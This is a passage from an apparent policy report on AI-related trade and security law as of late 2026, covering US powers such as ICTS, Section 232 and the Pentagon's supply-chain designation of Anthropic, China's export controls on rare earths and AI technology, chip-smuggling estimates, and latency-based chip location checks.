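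These are proposals, and the comparison with Huawei has limits. Huawei could update or service its equipment remotely, but a company that downloads a model can run it on a computer with no connection to China. The remaining danger is a hidden flaw in the weights, and the committee found that ordinary evaluations may miss it. Knowing which organisations use which models would help whether or not officials later impose a ban.

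Data-centre equipment fits the ICTS power better because it is physically imported and its maker can often access it from abroad. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns developers that intruders can manipulate the control systems that data centres depend on, and that state-sponsored hackers are already preparing footholds in critical infrastructure. Yet press reports in February 2026 said the Commerce Department had shelved planned restrictions on Chinese data-centre equipment ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi.

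### Tariffs on chips

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department investigates for up to 270 days, and the president then has 90 days to decide on a remedy, such as a tariff, a quota or a negotiated agreement. Courts usually defer to the finding. The power became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court held that emergency economic powers do not authorise tariffs.

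In January 2026, Trump used Section 232 to impose a narrow duty on advanced chips, through which the government also collects its share of H200 sales to China. So far, the government has used Section 232 more as a threat. Under an agreement with Taiwan that month, a Taiwanese company building a chip factory in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned output free of any Section 232 duty during construction, and 1.5 times after it opens.

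The exemption promises companies access in return for investing in American factories, and its terms are precise enough for them to plan around. In principle, a president could similarly exempt chips from factories that met a labour or environmental standard, but would have to explain how the standard protects national security.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The government is also a large customer, and it can exclude a supplier from its purchases. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

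American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two prohibitions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department.

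On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. After it refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic was then formally designated a supply chain risk under two procurement laws that define the term differently, and it had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court.

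| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | federal district court, California | federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
| Result | for Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | for the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

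In California, Judge Rita Lin found that most of the department's technical case did not hold up. Officials had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation, but the evidence showed that the company cannot alter or switch off a model once the department has installed it, or see what users type. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had wrongly denied the company a hearing beforehand. One of her reasons was that a senior official had emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day after the formal determination, saying "we are very close here". She also held that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that government lawyers had already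 said in the same case that contractors could use Claude for work outside the department.

The D.C. Circuit read the other law more broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a computer industry association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean simply arranging or controlling something skilfully. Under that reading, Anthropic can be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". The majority did not think the lack of a remote switch settled the matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version in training and the department will need new versions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views about AI safety.

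Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and that a company openly enforcing its contract deceives nobody. Her reading seems the better one. The majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" in this law and "an adversary" in the other, but that phrase concerns who may pose a risk, while Henderson's argument is about what they must do. The department also tests each new version before using it, which reduces the danger of an unwelcome surprise.

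Both rulings were in effect in the autumn, so the department could keep Claude out of its systems under one law but not the other. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

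### The Defense Production Act

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened the opposite, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the two limits. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders first. Its regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, so Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a different product. The government could have answered that the limits existed only in the contract. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, but Lin cited it as evidence against him, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a saboteur.

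The same act was the basis for the closest thing the United States has had to a national safety rule for AI developers. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act's information-gathering power to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and the results of their safety tests. The duty applied even to American companies with no foreign investors, exports or government contracts. It did not require companies to run any particular test. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before a court had ruled on whether the act authorized the reporting requirement.

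### Discretion and its uses

| Power | Who decides | Part of the chain | Can it require conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | committee; president for a ban | American companies with foreign investors | yes, by mitigation agreement |
| UK investment act | minister | companies, assets and licences linked to Britain | yes, by conditions |
| EU investment screening | member states | companies in the EU | yes, under national law |
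| Outward investment rules | Treasury | Chinese chipmakers and AI developers | no, only bans and reports |
| ICTS | Commerce Secretary | foreign equipment and software, possibly models | yes, by conditions and supplier checks |
| Section 232 | president | imported chips and equipment | indirectly, by exemptions |
| Procurement exclusion | Defense Secretary, for the department | models and software the department uses | indirectly, by threat of exclusion |
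| Defense Production Act | president | American producers | yes, by reports and priority orders |

Critics say officials use these powers for aims that have little to do with security. One of their best examples is Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, which Biden blocked on security grounds in January 2025 and Trump allowed that June, after Nippon promised about $11 billion of investment and gave the government a special share with a veto over some plant closures. General Motors and Toyota lobbied for the bill that would keep Chinese cars out of their market. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, blames the problem in AI on the lack of a federal statute, which leaves officials to rely on "ad hoc legal contortions" through export controls and supply chain designations.

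A decision can be right even when the motives behind it are mixed. Steel mills matter in a long war, and Chinese cars do carry cameras and modems. Officials also see intelligence that they can't publish, and they answer for the result if a supplier fails. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion after weighing the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that a vendor creates uncertainty for commanders when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer thinks Lin gave that too little weight.

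That argument justifies buying from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed and had offered to help with, but not Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from contractors' private business. It is also a poor reason to call an open disagreement sabotage. Officials' discretion is easiest to defend when they are choosing their own suppliers or judging a foreign buyer on secret evidence, and it becomes harder to defend as the penalty spreads to customers who have nothing to do with the military.

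The designation also punished Anthropic for setting its own limits on what customers could do with Claude. Anthropic had set them because it thought some uses were unsafe, and the government used a security power to try to remove them. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation. A rival considering such limits for its own contracts now has to weigh them against the possible loss of its government business.

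## China's own controls on materials, technology and purchases

Until about 2020, China was mostly a target of export controls. Since then it has built a legal system for imposing its own, which its commerce ministry now uses to withhold refined metals and AI technology from foreigners. Officials also take advantage of China's importance as a customer by telling Chinese companies which foreign chips to avoid.

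### The legal system

China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, in a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, note that it covers re-export, transit and related services as well as ordinary exports. The State Council, China's cabinet, added detailed regulations on dual-use goods in 2024. An exporter applies to the commerce ministry with its contract, a technical description and a certificate from the foreign buyer naming the end user and the use. The ministry has 45 working days to decide, and a licence for a single transaction lasts up to a year. The fine for shipping goods worth more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) without a licence is five to ten times their value, whereas the maximum civil fine in the United States is twice the value.

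Like BIS, the ministry lists foreign organisations by name. In June 2026 it added ten American organisations to its control list, which bars Chinese exporters from sending them dual-use goods, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The ministry also keeps an "unreliable entity list" of foreign companies that it thinks have harmed China's security or cut off Chinese firms without a commercial reason, and it can stop them from trading with China or investing there. In October 2025 it added TechInsights to this second list. TechInsights is the research firm that had found TSMC's silicon inside a Huawei processor.

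Other laws are meant to counter foreign sanctions. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government freeze the assets of those it lists and forbid dealings with them. It also bars anyone from helping to carry out "discriminatory" foreign measures against Chinese companies, which can sue for their losses. Under separate rules from the same year, a company in China must tell the commerce ministry within 30 days if a foreign law wrongly stops it from dealing with a third country. The ministry can then order the company not to comply with that law.

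### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China began with controls on gallium and germanium. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its rules on immersion lithography machines, China's commerce ministry announced that exporters would need licences for both metals. Gallium is used in power electronics and optical links, both of which data centres use, and germanium in optical fibre and some fast chips. The requirement took effect in August, and Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that month while exporters waited for approval.

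In December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the ministry went further and banned, in principle, sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It has since suspended that ban and most recently extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to 王 (2026), in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the same notice's ban on exports to American military users still applies. China also restricts exports of gallium extraction technology, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. This makes it harder for other countries to build their own refineries.

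Rare earths matter to AI mainly because they are used in magnets, including those in the motors that position wafers in chipmaking machines. Since April 2025 China has required export licences for seven of these elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for five more and extended its controls to goods made abroad. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* notes that China had never before required a licence for a shipment between two foreign countries.

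According to Geopolitechs, the October rule covered three kinds of shipment: Chinese rare earths sent on from one foreign country to another, certain foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, and certain foreign goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. The second kind needed permission from Beijing if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the product's value. If a Japanese company sold a German motor maker $100,000 of magnets containing $100 of Chinese terbium, it would need that permission. Under the usual American threshold of 25 per cent, the magnets could contain up to $25,000 of controlled American parts without permission from Washington.

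The ministry also said it would review applications case by case if the goods were for making 14-nanometre or more advanced logic chips, or for AI with potential military uses. That chip threshold is close to the one BIS set in its own controls.

The Chinese rule resembles the American rules on foreign products, but it would be harder to apply. TSMC knows which companies built the machines in its factories, but a German motor maker may not know who refined the terbium in a magnet it bought through two other suppliers, and no laboratory test could reliably identify the refiner. The ministry would have to depend on paperwork and on the threat to stop future deliveries. That threat is serious because China refines nearly all of the heavier rare earths.

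The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but the ministry suspended them in November as part of the trade truce in which BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule. On 9 November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension by two months (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The extension covers six notices, listed in Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026), and expires on the same day as the American suspension. Licensing of the first seven elements continues (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)).

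| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, all destinations (2023) | in force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US (2024) | suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for US military users (2024) | in force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, all destinations (April 2025) | in force |
| Licences for five more, and for foreign-made goods (October 2025) | suspended to 10 January 2027 |

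### The draft list of AI technologies

China has published a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. It bans exports of some technologies and requires a licence for others, while unlisted ones can be exported freely. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require a licence to export technology for finding software flaws with AI's help (谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). It also covers some techniques for designing AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

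*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026), a Chinese news magazine article, lists the technical limits. A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) would be covered if it could break a job into 20 or more steps with at least 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of them. Another test for agents is whether 60 or more can work together efficiently.

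The first test for models uses the same number as BIS's abandoned ECCN 4E091. The ranking test is odder, because a model could lose its restricted status when a foreign competitor releases a better one. That might be deliberate, since the ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue as they fall behind. But a developer negotiating a year-long contract abroad would not know whether it would need a licence by the end of the contract.

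Whether a developer needs a Chinese licence depends as much on how it supplies its model as on how powerful the model is. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters, and Baidu has not published its weights. A bank in Jakarta could use it over the internet without any Chinese licence, but Baidu would need one to install the model on the bank's own servers.

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
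|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface | outside the controls |
| Has already published it openly | outside the controls |
| Publishes it openly for the first time | automatic licence |
| Runs it in its own data centre abroad | automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | ordinary licence |
| Sells the technology to a foreign owner | ordinary licence |

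The draft therefore controls weights but not access, whereas the US Commerce Department restricted access to Fable in June. Unrestricted access suits Chinese developers, who can earn money abroad while keeping the weights in China. It suits the Jakarta bank less well if the bank doesn't want to send its customers' data to China.

The exemption for open releases is more generous than many people expected. In July, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models. Trivium China, a research firm, read those talks as a sign that Beijing would restrict how widely China's open models could spread. The October text lets them spread, but an automatic licence still requires a filing, so officials would learn of each release and could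 tighten the terms later.

Public comment on the draft catalogue closed on 15 November. From the day the ministries published the draft until the final catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry. Exporters must judge for themselves whether the duty applies, and must register even transfers already under way. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry interview, says the duty covers cases where a foreigner becomes the owner or actual controller of technology held in China.

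DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first developers known to have registered. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, citing an account linked to state television. "Approval" may overstate what is formally a registration, though the practical difference for companies may be small. MiniMax's filing covers some recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and licensing abroad, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). A start-up founder quoted in the same article welcomed the process, saying that small companies had held back from foreign business because they had to guess what was allowed.

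The ministry's stated reasons include keeping AI under human control, and the ban on technology for malicious code could reduce a real danger. But like most American controls, the published limits do not depend on how carefully a developer tests its model.

### Refusing to buy, and refusing to sell a company

Chinese officials have also acted against American chips that the US government allowed companies to sell to China. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that Micron's memory chips had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor", pointing to calls in Congress for American chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had one. In September, according to press reports, the regulator told large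 internet companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. When Washington began to license the H200, Beijing first told customs officers to keep it out, according to press accounts from January 2026. It then let some large companies buy the chip under certain conditions.

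Much of this guidance is unpublished, so Chinese companies can't look up what they may buy, and Nvidia has nothing to challenge in court. The guidance seems intended to guarantee Huawei and other Chinese designers a market while their chips are still worse, but Chinese AI developers lose access to better hardware. It also weakens American licence conditions, since a Chinese company won't accept terms for chips that its government has told it not to buy.

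Beijing has also stopped the sale of an AI company. Manus, whose American investor had faced questions from the US Treasury, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026, the office that screens foreign investment for security risks prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. 荣智慧 writes that the case shaped the October draft, and cites a Fudan University institute that called the move to Singapore "bath-style" expansion, in which a company washes off its Chinese origins before a sale.

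Both companies were headquartered outside China, so the order's force probably came from what each still had to lose in China. Meta, for example, earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. State Council rules on outward investment, in force since July 2026, give officials another way to stop a similar move.

### A copy, an answer or something else

China's controls largely use American legal techniques. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) likens the terms of the October 2025 rule to the US rules on foreign goods. The Chinese notices also included a provision on companies at least half owned by listed ones, days after BIS issued a similar provision in its Affiliates Rule. China's commerce ministry partly accepts the comparison and says its AI draft follows international practice.

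Chinese scholars tend to stress that American measures provoked China's controls. Cui's *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, a trade lawyer's account of the dispute, starts with the publication of the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025, ten days before China's notices. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University and Wang Chong of Sichuan University also describe the controls as a response in their chapter of the Dutch-funded study. The dates support this view, since the gallium ban and the rare-earth licences each followed an American measure within days. But officials can hardly have drafted six technical notices in ten days, so the Affiliates Rule explains the timing of the notices better than their content.

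Qiao-Franco and colleagues think the system's main purpose is deterrence and coercion in economic conflict, with industrial policy as a secondary benefit. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese commerce ministry institute, told Global Times that the controls protect national security and help prevent wider instability. These accounts differ more in tone than substance, because a government that wants to deter others will also call its threats defensive.

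Deterrence explains China's controls on materials, which Beijing has tightened and relaxed as Washington tightened and relaxed its own. It explains the purchasing guidance and the technology catalogue less well, because the guidance continued after the United States offered better chips, and the catalogue is meant to keep know-how in China whatever Washington does. China is using these two instruments to build an industry through security law, with methods based less on the American model.

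### Nexperia

The Dutch company Nexperia makes simple transistors and diodes used in cars, power supplies and most other electronics. The United States put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. According to papers later published by an Amsterdam court, American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to avoid the same restrictions.

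The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia on 29 September 2025. The next day, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take power over the company's main decisions. He said he feared its technology and production would leave Europe, and denied acting on American orders. A week later, the court suspended Zhang, citing concerns about conflicts of interest.

On 4 October the Chinese commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting its products. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of its output to China for packaging, mostly to a plant in Dongguan. The Chinese unit told its staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and head office stopped sending it wafers. Carmakers soon ran short of parts that cost a few cents each, and Honda cut production. After Trump and Xi agreed to their truce, China began to exempt civilian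 orders from the ban, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. The company remained divided, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation into its management.

Each government could give a security reason for its actions, none of which was meant to stop car production. Qiao-Franco and colleagues argue that poor diplomatic preparation probably made the dispute worse and that better handling could have contained it. That seems fair about the Dutch order, since the Dutch minister could have consulted Beijing and the carmakers first. But Nexperia's owner would still have been on the Entity List, and Nexperia's European wafers would still have depended on a Chinese factory.

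### When the orders conflict

Suppose a German company, through a subsidiary in Suzhou, sells vacuum pumps with American parts to a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. The company risks American penalties if it delivers the pumps without a BIS licence, but if the company stops deliveries, the customer may sue it in China for carrying out a discriminatory foreign measure.

The company should first check whether American law covers these pumps. If it doesn't, refusing to deliver exposes the company to legal risk in China, with no legal order to excuse the refusal. If it does, the company can apply for an American licence and stop only the deliveries that need one. If the contract makes delivery conditional on export permission, the company can rely on that clause, though a Chinese court might not accept it. If the Chinese ministry has ordered the subsidiary to ignore the American rule, the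 subsidiary can ask for an exemption.

If these steps all fail, the company has to choose which market to give up, or split its business so that a Chinese unit works without American parts, staff or instructions. Nvidia has faced a version of this problem. Chinese regulators approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that it kept supplying the Chinese market on fair terms. American export controls later stopped it from selling many of its products there, and in September 2025 the regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law.

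Foreign rules on conduct can provoke similar measures. In August 2026 China sanctioned seven American companies and tightened controls on exports of drone-related goods to the United States. *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), from the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, explains that China was responding to American bans on foreign equipment and to import bans on 43 Chinese companies over alleged forced labour. Because China responded to all of these together, it is unclear how much the forced-labour bans contributed.

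Even a request for information can conflict with Chinese law. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. In August 2026 the justice ministry ruled that the European Union had exceeded its jurisdiction in how it investigated the Chinese retailer JD.com over subsidies, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). If an American chip licence required a data centre in Shanghai to send its safety test results to BIS, the operator might need the Chinese government's permission to comply.

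## Enforcement and measured effects

American officials also need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a chip buyer in Shanghai. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges each visit and accompanies the inspectors, so the buyer knows when to expect them.

### Inspections and penalties

BIS finds violations mostly through records and informants. Its agents compare customs declarations with licences, read banks' reports of suspicious payments, and take tips from competitors and employees. Some companies also report their own violations in the hope of a smaller fine. BIS officers made about 1,500 visits to buyers in fiscal 2023, some before granting a licence, to check that the business was real, and others after delivery, to count the goods.

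The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people to enforce export controls. In 2024 it employed fewer than 600 people and kept about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of South-East Asia and Australia from Singapore. Its budget was $191 million a year until Congress raised it to $235 million for fiscal 2026. Nvidia had sales of about $216 billion in its last full financial year, or more than the new BIS budget every ten hours. An officer can count the servers in a data centre in about a day, but checking how carefully the tenants test their models would take far longer and need different specialists.

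BIS closes small cases with a warning letter and larger ones with a fine or an order barring the offender from exporting, and it refers the worst to the Justice Department. In July 2025 Cadence, the design-software company, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Prosecutors have also brought a series of cases over AI chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes one in which three people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California for shipment to China through Thailand. Penalties can come years after the violation. Applied Materials paid a $252 million penalty in 2026 for shipments made mostly in 2021 and 2022, and the best AI chip on the market falls two generations behind in four years.

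Fines alone may not deter a smuggler. Suppose one buys servers for $10 million and sells them in China for $20 million. The maximum civil fine, taken as twice the purchase price, is $20 million, so the smuggler makes a profit on average unless the chance of paying it is at least 50 per cent. With a mark-up of 28 per cent, as in one known case, a 14 per cent chance would be enough to cancel the average profit. The risk of prison adds a deterrent for people whom American police can arrest, but many of those involved live elsewhere.

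### How many chips reach China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from known cases. The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the arithmetic capacity of one H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.3.

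The total comes from two estimates, one based on export cases and the other on Chinese dealers. The first starts with the indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts this figure for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then scales it up for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year and adds an amount for buyers who don't use dealers. Running both calculations many times with random values for the uncertain inputs gave a median of 530,000 for the first and 700,000 for the second.

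Both calculations contain large guesses. Epoch AI's central assumption is that a quarter of all diversion is detected, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range for that rate is 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote puts the top at 60). At 10 per cent, the true total is ten times what investigators have found, and at 80 per cent it is a quarter more. The assumed sales of a typical dealer range from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Two cases, one involving servers made by the American company Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 90 per cent of the alleged computing power on the export side. If either turns out to be much smaller than alleged, the estimate will fall substantially.

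| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first of the three estimates, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), put smuggled chips at between 1 and 40 per cent of China's capacity for training models in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. All three agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on CNAS's.

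Customs records offer a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in Epoch AI's cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons, because importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they seem to be heading. Still, a sixfold gap in servers from a country that American officials already suspected is hard to dismiss.

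### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, became one of Nvidia's larger customers in South-East Asia. According to the Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI used, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000. They could have gone to China, or some could have been in warehouses or awaiting installation. Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

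On 8 December 2026, prosecutors in New York named Megaspeed in a criminal case for the first time. They charged Shuwei Shao with conspiring with Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang to divert servers to China, "including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). Shao heads a Chinese electronics company that works with Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*. Liaw and Chang are former officials of an American server maker. Prosecutors had first charged them in March, along with Ting-Wei Sun, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* described Chang at that time as a fugitive. Each defendant in the December indictment faces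 three conspiracy counts: to violate ECRA, to smuggle and to defraud the United States, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

The March indictment concerned $2.5 billion of servers that went to an unnamed intermediary. Prosecutors alleged that $510 million of these reached China in April and May 2025, and said that the intermediary could not have housed most of what it ordered. In its estimate, Epoch AI treated the intermediary and Megaspeed as different companies, but the December charges link the two, so the estimate might count some chips twice.

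House investigators had questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for more than 11 hours the week before, on 1 December. In their summary of the transcript, they counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" (PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026)). Part of the inquiry concerned his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that she is a Chinese agent.

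In the Senate two days later, Huang said he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He said the diversion happened after manufacturers had built the chips into servers, among end users who "are not my customers". Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about from the press. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren called the affair a "huge national security scandal" and that Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, warned of a possible cover-up.

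| Claim | Who makes it | Position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips are missing | Bloomberg | press report; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Three men conspired to divert servers, partly for Megaspeed | federal prosecutors | charged, no verdict |
| Smugglers are taking Nvidia chips to China | Huang, under oath | conceded in general terms |
| Nvidia knowingly supplied a smuggler | suspected by some legislators | Huang denies it; a Justice Department official says there is no evidence |

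The last row matters most for Nvidia because a company can have "knowledge" in the legal sense without being certain, so Nvidia's position depends on what anyone had told it about Megaspeed. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed. Nvidia's defence would be much weaker if it kept selling after officials warned it, but the government would be embarrassed if officials suspected Megaspeed and said nothing. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

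### Location checks

Huang also told senators that Nvidia had built a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which helps identify and locate chips, but that some customers and countries might refuse it. The Chip Security Act would limit their ability to refuse.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. Suppose BIS wants to know whether a chip registered in Johor is still there. A trusted server in Singapore sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware, so that no other device can answer for it, and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the reply sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

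greatest distance = speed of light × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

If the signal and the reply take two milliseconds in total, the chip is within 300 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because that round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight.

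A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be in China or the network may be busy. Near a border, even a fast reply may be inconclusive. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip that replies to a server in Hanoi within two milliseconds could be in either Vietnam or China. A thief who extracted the chip's key could have another device answer in its place, and a chip cut off from the network gives no reply.

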